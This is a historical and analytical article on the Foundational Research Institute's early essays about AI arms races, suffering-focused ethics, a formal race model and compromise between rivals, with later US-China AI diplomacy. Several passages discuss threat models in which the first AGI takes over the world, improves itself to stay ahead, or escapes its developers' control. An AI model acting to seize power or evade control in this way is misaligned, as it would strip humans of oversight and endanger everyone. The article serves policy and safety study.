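# Early Foundational Research Institute writings on AI arms races, conflict and worst-case outcomes

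## The Foundational Research Institute and the ideas its authors started from

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. It worked under that name from 2013 to 2020 and continues as the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London. Between 2013 and 2018 its authors published essays on races to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), on bargaining and war between rival powers, and on "s-risks", their name for risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale. Most are informal web essays for readers in the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

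### Founding, people and renaming

Volunteers started FRI in July 2013, and it had no expenses that year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. Brian Tomasik, one of the founders, then worked on search ranking for Microsoft's Bing. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* (Timelines), Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to choose a name for an organisation that would research future suffering, and he left Microsoft that October to concentrate on research. On his CV, Tomasik calls himself a cofounder but does not name the others. He also says there that he raised the whole 2015 budget and hired the first full-time employee.

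Tomasik was already known among effective altruists and had been publishing essays on his own website since 2006. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, interviewed him before FRI existed. In *Interview with Brian Tomasik*, Tomasik describes giving part of his Microsoft salary to animal charities and marvels at how fast the movement was growing.

FRI's founding city is harder to identify. In 2015, two associations in Basel, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, ran its activities. *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (Johnson, 2017) described it as a Berlin-based group in July 2017, and its ties to London came later.

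The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page is also slightly inaccurate in saying that CLR began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. GBS Switzerland transferred its activities to that foundation only in November 2015, more than two years after FRI started, and the foundation's website, in its record for 2014, lists FRI as a body with which GBS Switzerland collaborated. FRI shared people and money with the Swiss groups before it had a formal tie to them. It spent only about 28,000 US dollars in 2014 and about 72,000 Swiss francs in 2015, when its spending was 6.5 per cent of the Swiss groups' total. In 2016 the foundation assigned it roughly 439,000 francs, half of that year's unrestricted donations.

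Tomasik wrote the early essays on cooperation and arms races. GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik* page lists him as FRI's director, but by October 2016 he was its research lead, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016). Lukas Gloor wrote the group's mission statement and, with David Althaus, its 2016 paper on astronomical suffering. Kaj Sotala, who won a grant in the Future of Life Institute's first round of AI safety funding in 2015, wrote with Gloor on superintelligence. Max Daniel was executive director by 2017 and brought s-risks to a wider audience in a conference talk that June. Caspar Oesterheld worked on cooperation between agents who make decisions in similar ways. Tobias Baumann wrote on defusing threats. He and Magnus Vinding founded a separate group in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry.

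FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020. In its announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that its strategy had shifted to building a community of researchers working on s-risks, and that it had moved to London to recruit them. The staff had also come to find the old name "confusing and grandiose" for so small a group, and British law restricts the word "institute". They left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism. The group did not become independent until the end of 2021, after it had registered as a British charity on 7 July of that year (Charity Commission, *Governing document*).

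### The moral view and the vocabulary

FRI's authors started from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Suppose a policy would create a thousand happy people and one person whose whole life is torture. A classical utilitarian weighs the total happiness against the total suffering and may well accept the policy. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a later CLR introduction by DiGiovanni, describes several views that make the policy harder to accept. If suffering weighs more than happiness, the happy lives could still justify the policy, but there would have to be far more of them. If preventing extreme suffering has absolute priority, no number of happy lives is enough. People who accept the Asymmetry also reject the policy, because they think creating a miserable life is bad and creating a happy one is at best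 neutral.

As an organisation, FRI took a fairly mild position on suffering. Gloor wrote in *Our Mission* that extreme suffering "cannot be outweighed easily by large amounts of happiness", and that the group also valued happiness, flourishing and people's life goals. (The Center on Long-Term Risk's archive lists *Our Mission* under June 2016, though the surviving wording may be later.) Tomasik's personal view was stricter. In *History of this website*, on his site Essays on Reducing Suffering, he recalls being an ordinary utilitarian until 2006, when he began to feel that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of torture.

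Gloor's second premise, that terrible outcomes do not require anyone to intend them, matters more for the essays on competition. People treat animals with more sympathy now than in the Middle Ages, when some tortured them for entertainment. Yet people harm vastly more animals than before, because better veterinary medicine and nutrition made intensive farming cheap, and supply and demand caused it to expand. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion in 2020. Gloor feared that space travel and superhuman AI would repeat this pattern. The analogy shows that good intentions are a weak safeguard when incentives work against them, but a single case cannot establish how likely a repetition is.

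The remaining vocabulary came mostly from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the people around him. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Examples would be an engineered virus that killed everyone or a world dictatorship that permanently halted all progress.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, from drafting contracts to designing bridges. In 2013, Tomasik contrasted AGI with the software of the day, such as Google's search algorithms, which did one job and did not need general intelligence, whereas a capable robot would. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain, such as a system that could invent and build the means of settling other planets without human help.

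Gloor gave two reasons for making superintelligence FRI's main subject. A superintelligence could develop further technologies by itself, and it would be much better than any human society at preserving its goals, so whoever influenced those goals might shape the future for thousands or even millions of years. The second reason assumes that a superintelligence would have definite, lasting goals. DiGiovanni made that assumption explicit in a later guide, arguing only that an AI will tend to protect its goals to the extent that it is an agent with goals of its own.

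A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government with a monopoly on military power would count, whether democratic or tyrannical, and so would a single AI system that nobody could overrule. In a multipolar scenario, several AI systems or AI-equipped powers hold comparable strength. For example, the United States and China might each rely on advanced AI, with neither able to dictate to the other. Which of the two to expect depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik expected a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society adapt together to gradual advances, though he did not rule out a single project pulling far ahead. A soft takeoff allows for many powers, which fits poorly with the assumption in his arms race essay that whoever builds the first AGI can take over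 the world.

Artificial sentience is the capacity of a machine or program to have experiences, including painful ones. If a complete software copy of a human brain felt pain when its simulated hand touched a simulated flame, it would be sentient. People disagree about whether any software could be sentient, and part of FRI's case depends on the answer. Johnson's 2017 critique was aimed at functionalism, the theory that consciousness consists in what a brain does, not what it is made of. Functionalism allows for software that suffers, but Johnson argued that it offers no definition of suffering that could settle a disagreement about which systems suffer. His objection affects estimates of how much digital minds might suffer. It mostly doesn't affect the arguments about races and wars, which can harm people and animals whether or not machines can be sentient.

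### Earlier work on AI races and singletons

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), published nearly a decade before FRI existed, Bostrom described futures in which unchecked competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but eliminates every kind of being that people care about. He argued that under some conditions only globally coordinated control could prevent this. His essay *What Is a Singleton?* (2005) named the sort of agency that could exercise such control. The 2004 scenarios don't depend on malice or malfunctioning machines, so the idea that competition alone might ruin the future was available to FRI's authors from the start.

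Later work addressed AI races directly. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong presented *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* at a philosophy and computing conference in Spain in July 2009. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability in which each system helps to build a better one. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, cited their paper to support the point that better government surveillance makes a secret private AI project harder to sustain. He also quoted a footnote from a 2010 article on the intelligence explosion by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers concluded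 that "one might even expect an AI arms race at some point."

Shulman (2011) then described how competition could weaken caution. More computing power would let AI systems run faster than people can think, or in very many copies, which would speed up progress and make close human supervision impossible. Rivals might adopt plainly risky systems to gain an advantage, and the powers most optimistic about the danger would tend to take the lead. In the same abstract, Shulman asked whether international agreements could regulate such a race and discussed the barriers to AI arms control.

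The economist James Miller had already described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012): each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. When Tomasik's essay appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong as *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Miller posted the passage in the comments.

In October 2013, two months before that essay, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a formal model of several teams competing to build the first AI, which is assumed to be enormously powerful. Each team can improve its chances of finishing first by skimping on safety. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by deviating alone. According to the abstract in the LessWrong post *AI arms race*, more teams or more enmity between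 them can raise the danger, especially when willingness to take risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information also raises the danger. Tomasik cited this paper for his claim that arms races encourage risk-taking.

By the end of 2013, people outside FRI had already named the AI arms race, modelled it and started to ask whether treaties could restrain it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to far more readers when it appeared in 2014. In its chapter on strategy, he added that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Not all readers found the picture convincing. *Superintelligence 28*, part of a LessWrong reading group on the book, includes the remark that the book's simple race model might not match real competition, which mixes market rivalry between firms with national security programmes. Tomasik had already written the first versions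 of his main essays on cooperation when the book came out, so it could not have shaped them, but it did influence a revised version of one essay.

### The writings and their revisions

Tomasik put two dates on each of his essays, one for the first version and one for the last update. The principal writings, in order of first appearance, are these:

- 24 February 2013 (last update December 2017): Tomasik, *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*
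- 26 July 2013 (February 2018): Tomasik, *Gains from Trade through Compromise*
- Autumn 2013 (February 2016): Tomasik, *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*
- 23 October 2013 (December 2015): Tomasik, *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*
- 5 December 2013 (February 2016): Tomasik, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*
- 3 January 2014 (June 2016): Tomasik, *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*
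- 16 January 2014 (October 2017): Tomasik, *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*
- September 2016: Althaus and Gloor, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*
- June 2017: Daniel, *S-risks: Why They Are the Worst Existential Risks*, a talk in Boston
- 2017: Sotala and Gloor, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, in the journal *Informatica*
- 10 August 2017: Oesterheld, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*
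- 20 February 2018: Baumann, *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats*

The first essay on the list is older than FRI. Tomasik's seven pieces on cooperation all date from the same eleven months, and the paper by Althaus and Gloor came more than two years after the last of them.

The second date on each essay matters a good deal because Tomasik kept revising his FRI essays, as he did the pages on his personal site. "I edit my pages constantly as my views change," he wrote about that site. The arms race essay is the clearest case. Its PDF is headed "Dec. 2013", but it includes material that can't have been in the original. It discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, and its reference list includes journal articles from 2016. To support the view that governments will come to dominate AI development, Tomasik also quotes a 2015 blog post by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI;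 a later repost, *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, confirms the year.

The LessWrong posting preserves an earlier version of the text. In it, Tomasik predicted that the American military would eventually confiscate an advanced AI project "from Google or Goldman Sachs". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), the web version with the 2016 update, Facebook replaces Goldman Sachs. The posting also described global governance as "a Leviathan or singleton", a phrase Tomasik later cut. The core of the argument, including the claim that the first AI could take over the world, is the same in both. The online mirror of the LessWrong posting has lost some passages, so a sentence missing from it may still date from 2013, unless it cites something published in 2014 or later.

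## Tomasik's 2013 essay on AI arms races

Tomasik wrote *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* for effective altruists deciding where to donate. He thought governments would probably end up building AGI, and that hostile governments would build it more dangerously than friendly ones. If he was right, charities that make governments friendlier do some good that donors had not been counting. He spent much of the essay on his doubts about whether arms control has ever worked and whether he should be discussing the subject in public.

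The Center on Long-Term Risk's PDF and web page have almost the same text and the same date of last update. The PDF adds a list of references and dates an article by the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood to 1990, while the web page dates it to 1987. The older LessWrong posting is more useful for dating the arguments. Its paragraph on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lacks a later sentence comparing AI with robotic and nanotech weapons, so Tomasik probably added the essay's closing sections on robotic and nanotech weapons during a revision. The surviving posting also doesn't mention Greenwood or the law professor John McGinnis, but both had published before 2013, so their absence doesn't prove he added them later.

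### Why governments would take over

Tomasik thought the American military would at some point confiscate the leading AGI project for national security reasons, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He thought a powerful military would have to be very naive to leave AGI in private hands. He conceded that the US government as a whole was slow and incompetent with computers, but pointed to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and past successes such as the Manhattan Project and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

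Much of this defence seems to have come from the LessWrong discussion. The post itself only mentioned DARPA's research funding in brackets. One commenter joked about governments that couldn't manage simple websites, and others cited ARPA's invention of the internet and the NSA's lead in cryptography in reply. Another guessed that the best engineers would rather work at Google for $150,000 than for the government at $200,000. Tomasik replied that governments could prohibit private development, just as they prevent private sales of advanced weapons. His prediction therefore depends less on whether governments are good at building AI than on whether they see it as a threat, and he agreed with a commenter that they might not.

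Tomasik listed three ways for private AI to escape a government takeover. AI might improve so suddenly that nobody had time to react. The developers might stay hidden, though better surveillance makes that harder. Or they might move to a haven country, though other states would probably try to prevent it. A commenter added that governments, "still in the process of noticing the internet", might miss what was happening.

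### What hostility does to an AI project

A government could fail to see the risks of AI, or use AI and robots to build a totalitarian state. Tomasik thought international conflict would make both outcomes worse. In his summary, he said hostility would lead to more risk-taking, more hostile aims and worse judgment. He cited a formal model for risk-taking but wrote almost nothing about judgment in the essay. He did tell a commenter that people are more likely to botch the process when "pressed for time".

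His example of hostile aims was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. A country in the middle of a cold war would hardly agree to count its enemy's wishes. A LessWrong commenter objected that it might not matter much which group the AI started from. Tomasik accepted this and added to the posting that Americans who had become enlightened enough would presumably come to count Chinese values too. He worried instead about cruder methods, such as an ordinary democratic vote, where leaving out the Chinese would make a difference and give China more reason to fear an American AI.

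Bostrom had argued that rivals would not share safety research. In the revised essay, Tomasik added that they would not share capabilities research either. Secrecy would leave each team knowing less about safety but give everyone more time, and he could not tell which effect was larger. The answer depends on questions he did not address, such as how much rivals steal from each other and whether safety researchers can use the extra years well without better systems to study.

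Tomasik did not think all races were bad. Competition between companies benefits their customers, and the police benefit when both prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma inform on each other. Races also speed up innovation, which is welcome if the innovation is beneficial and not risky, but he thought general AI did not meet both conditions.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Tomasik cited a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins, so either higher capability or fewer precautions can help a team win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

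Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is close to 0, risk-taking decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

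Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below *s − d*, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it stays out, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower stays out as long as

*s − d ≤ s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s ≤ d/e*.

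The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't give the follower a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues give this level as *d/e*, the lead divided by enmity, or 1 if *d/e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity halves to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4. The follower is then indifferent between competing and staying out, because winning with a safety of 0.2 is worth 0.2 to it and staying out is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. Once enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

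Tomasik made the same point without the algebra when he recommended reducing nationalism. If neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, he wrote, "there would be no point in having the race." This is the case *e* = 0. But if the teams are exactly level (*d* = 0), the formula puts the winner's safety at 0 for any enmity above zero. Making rivals somewhat friendlier therefore helps only if the leader has some margin to use for precautions.

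What the teams know makes a large difference. With *µ* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

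The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, and a leader that knows every team's capability cuts safety when the runner-up is close. If none of the *n* teams has this information, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε/*n* in risk. Setting the gain equal to the added risk gives *s = µ/en*, up to a maximum of 1.

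More teams usually mean more danger. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, having more teams slightly lowers the risk, because the winner among many teams is seldom one of the weak ones that take risks. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

All this knowledge is about who is ahead, whereas Bostrom and Tomasik had technical knowledge in mind when they discussed sharing. The model therefore can't show whether secrecy between laboratories helps on balance. Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing technologies and merging projects to build trust and reduce the number of teams.

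The model is also very simple. It assumes that every team judges the risk correctly, so it leaves out Shulman's fear that the powers that took the danger least seriously would take the lead. It also has each team choose only once. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on arms competition, criticises static models of this kind because real arms competition has no fixed end date and a threat to resume racing might hold an agreement together. Tomasik had made a similar point in reply to a LessWrong commenter who expected no cooperation. He wrote that countries that break an AI agreement still have to deal with each other, and that an international body could pay countries to comply.

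### Remedies and the record of arms control

Tomasik's proposals ranged from better treaties to world government. In the model, multicultural tolerance lowers enmity, verification and stronger international institutions reduce the gains from cheating, and a world government cuts the number of teams to one. Tomasik thought a world government might be the best hope in the long run, since the American states do not race each other under a single US government with a monopoly on military development. He added that people should not rely on it alone, and should prepare forms of arms control that work between existing nations.

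Tomasik called verification a historical weak point of nuclear arms control, since a country that can't check on its rival may suspect it of arming in secret. A commenter observed that for AI, a government might need only a few programmers in a few rooms. In fictional scenarios that Miller posted in the same discussion, an American president considers mutual monitoring but rejects it because each side would build a fake programme for the other to watch. Tomasik agreed that AI would be much harder to verify than nuclear weapons. He mentioned lie detection, an idea from Shulman and Armstrong's 2009 paper, but wasn't sure that governments would accept it "even when the future of the galaxy is at stake."

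Leading AI projects have turned out to need enormous amounts of computing power, which is harder to hide than a few programmers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests tracking computing power and electricity use to verify what rivals are doing. Such tracking may not always work. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance without large data centres.

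Tomasik's pessimism about treaties came from the history of arms control. Greenwood had found in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to develop. He allowed that SALT II might have limited how many more warheads the Soviet Union put on existing missiles. He later thought the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces more significant, but it too had only stopped a particular use of known technology. McGinnis argued that a global agreement on AI weapons would meet the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament, because such weapons bring prestige and no international institution could verify a ban.

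Greenwood's finding concerns limits on research, but treaties can also cap numbers or forbid a use without holding back research. In his section on nanotechnology, Tomasik cited bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes. He took this part of his argument from the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who wanted inspections of military nanotechnology at any time and in any place. But if the danger of AGI lies in building it at all, a treaty that only restricts its uses comes too late, and Greenwood's record is discouraging for treaties that would restrict its development.

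Later writers have explained why AI arms control might be harder still. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, call AI an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, add that disarmament usually frees money for schools and hospitals, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would lose the cures and wealth it might bring. They propose that the two countries jointly fund the best AI laboratory in the world and split the computing power for running its models. A LessWrong commenter had suggested a large international consortium in 2013. Goldstein and Salib's version would remove the reason to race as long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead, but each country would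 still have to trust that the other had no better laboratory hidden.

Tomasik suspected that technical research of the kind done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, had higher expected value than work on international cooperation, which he recommended to people who didn't want to fund that research. He also noted that a hasty race makes nations worse off but might make the resulting unsafe AIs better off, which would make the overall loss smaller if the AIs' preferences matter. Even so, he thought it was possible to "reduce suffering" if everyone went more slowly. This phrase is the essay's only mention of suffering, FRI's central subject.

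### Whether to discuss races at all

A friend had warned Tomasik that publicity might start the race by leading governments to take AGI seriously as a weapon. They would then begin sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Information that does harm by spreading is called an information hazard. Tomasik worried about a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each publish something alone and the one who most underestimates the harm does so. Before posting on LessWrong, he sought opinions in two private conversations and found a consensus in favour of posting there. A commenter still asked, with some disbelief, whether he had really published an idea while asking whether anyone should publish it.

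Tomasik gave several reasons for thinking the risk was small. Films had already made powerful AI familiar, so nobody could contain the basic idea. Governments can't negotiate limits on a technology they don't understand, and if they considered it decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. A country would also lose little by waiting while most research was public. Discussing a race explicitly makes a stronger case for cooperation than general appeals to harmony do. Finally, he had hardly ever heard experts on military arms races complain of too much publicity, though he acknowledged that he wouldn't hear from those who thought silence was wiser.

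Tomasik also thought a race between two governments might well be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, because two parties can sign a treaty, while a dozen may find it impossible to coordinate. Alerting governments might therefore help, and they could impose moratoria on private work, but alerting them would also encourage private developers to hurry before that happened. He suggested that if publicity proved harmful, people could promote international cooperation without explaining why.

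His best argument, the one about time, depended on governments starting decades early. The friend's worry has held up fairly well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country which races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that public evidence did not support the view that China was racing to AGI. On their account, the harmful message is that a race is already under way, whereas Tomasik had presented a race as something governments could still avoid.

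### Many racers and one winner

Tomasik's essay describes many competitors before AGI but only one afterwards, because he assumes that whoever builds the first AI "can take over the world". Armstrong and colleagues make much the same assumption, and their model ends when the first team finishes its AI.

A LessWrong commenter immediately disputed this, arguing that the first operating system, search engine and government had not taken over the world, and that pioneers usually lose to bigger competitors who come later. Tomasik replied that the first hominid species with human-level intelligence had taken over, and that an AI might do so by running very fast and improving itself to stay ahead. But he said his answer depended on secrecy, a qualification he never added to the essay. If research stayed fully public, he wrote, many teams might remain in close competition even after human-level AGI.

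Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no single step in capability necessarily brings domination. An AI at level 30 might be able to overwhelm rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep, since rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs or sabotage the data centre. An intelligence explosion could open a gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no government would have won. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, asks advocates of racing what a country that gets AGI a year or two before China intends to do before China catches up.

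A single winner is still possible, but states have less reason to race hard if the runner-up can catch up later. Losing would be much less frightening, which in the model means lower enmity and a safer leader. Several AGI powers would then have to live with each other, a situation Tomasik considered in his essays on compromise.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Private companies still build the leading AI models, and the American military has not confiscated any of them. Tomasik's forecast could still come true, because he gave no date and allowed for governments that only "partner closely with Google". So far, events have been closer to the "Wild West" that he thought would be harder to coordinate. His guess that AGI would emerge first in robots also looks wrong so far, since the most general systems grew out of language models trained on text while robotics lagged.

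The behavior that the model predicts, and that Tomasik expected from states, is easier to find among companies. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lets them relax their safeguards if competitors do. He also reports that outside testers get between a few days and a few weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He concedes that better testing procedures may explain some of the change, but thinks that, if so, companies would be catching more known faults before release.

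Tomasik called a race between the United States and China "one reasonable possibility". In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI was under way, on the grounds that government investment was low, researchers moved freely between countries, and anyone could download many leading models. Since then, American politicians have talked more as if they were in a race. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China.

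Yet the two governments are also talking. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials met again shortly before a September summit, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit, the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, though Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would count. The White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

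After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. This is a hard case of the verification problem, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

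Tomasik was right that rivals might look for agreements, and his doubts about how far they would get also hold up. Talks and a hotline do not limit what either country builds. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the détente. World government looks no closer. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at Shenzhen, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

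### The argument over racing since 2025

Advocates of racing accept much of Tomasik's picture but draw the opposite conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, summarize the case for it fairly. Advocates argue that AGI may be close, that a country with sole control of it could dominate the rest, that an authoritarian winner might entrench its rule permanently, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. They also argue that going faster need not be reckless. Safety researchers may need advanced AI systems both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow their work too. Advocates add that faster development would bring everyone the medical and economic benefits sooner.

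Kreps favors speed for a different reason. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when states can't tell what their rivals have and may strike out of fear. A quick and reasonably open race would, in her view, shorten that period. Her argument concerns a different danger from the one addressed by Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams are safest when they know least. A government that can see its rival's progress is less likely to start a war by mistake, but it may also drop its precautions if it sees that the rival is close behind.

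Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice of whether to race as a game in which only the order of the payoffs matters. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the other side does, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Miller described. They then reduce the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely, whether through nuclear war, misuse or loss of control, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination.

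They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On these numbers, however, racing is never worse than restraint. It ties with restraint if the rival holds back, and earns 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, so a nervous government could reasonably choose it. The case for restraint would be clearer if a catastrophe were worse than losing to a rival, a possibility the authors raise and set aside. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a firmer conclusion about superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if it can trust the other to do the same.

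The case against racing rests on the claim that a rival's decision depends on one's own. Racing gives a rival a reason to race too, while a government that holds back can still offer agreements or threaten to sabotage a runaway project, though threats risk escalation. The strongest reply is that some rivals will race regardless, in which case most of the risk already exists and joining in adds only a little to it while making defeat less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they don't think any government can be certain of that.

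## Tomasik's case for compromise between rivals, 2013-2014

Rivals who expect the first AGI to control the future could agree in advance to share the result instead of racing for it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, about four months before his arms race essay, Tomasik (2013) argued that such an agreement usually gives each side more than it can expect from fighting for full control. He credited many of the ideas to Carl Shulman. Some details may come from Tomasik's later revisions.

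### A settlement worth 60 to each side

Tomasik imagined two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, with all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values full victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

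The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They could keep some of every species and add robot animals, or simulations of wildlife without the pain. Tomasik guessed that the ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as victory. Each side would then be certain of 60 per cent of the value of victory, instead of an expected 50 per cent.

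The gain exists because the ecologists care more about big animals and variety than about the number of organisms, so they can lose most of the organisms and keep most of what they value. If they valued every animal equally, removing 60 per cent would leave them with 40 points, and the two sides together would have 100, the same as in the race.

Economists call this diminishing returns. Each side satisfies its most important wishes first, so further control adds less and less. In an appendix, Tomasik used the formula *E* = 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is what the welfarists get and *E* is the most the ecologists can then get. Raising the welfarists from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' maximum by only 1 point, but raising them from 90 to 100 lowers it by 19. When the welfarists get 60, the ecologists can get 64, slightly more than in Tomasik's story.

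Compromise also offers certainty, which is valuable to a party that dislikes gambling. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. A tiny part of the universe would satisfy her, so she values a guaranteed sliver almost as much as winning everything, which she is very unlikely to do. A settlement can work even if only one side dislikes gambling, just as insurance benefits both the buyer and an insurer who doesn't mind the risk of a single policy.

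Factions that are indifferent to risk can still trade if they want different things. A paperclip maker needs planets for their iron and carbon, while a faction that runs happy simulations needs stars for their energy. But Tomasik conceded in a footnote that if two such factions want exactly the same resources for incompatible purposes, neither strictly gains from compromise. A paperclip maker with two thirds of the power is indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of the resources and a two-thirds chance of all of them.

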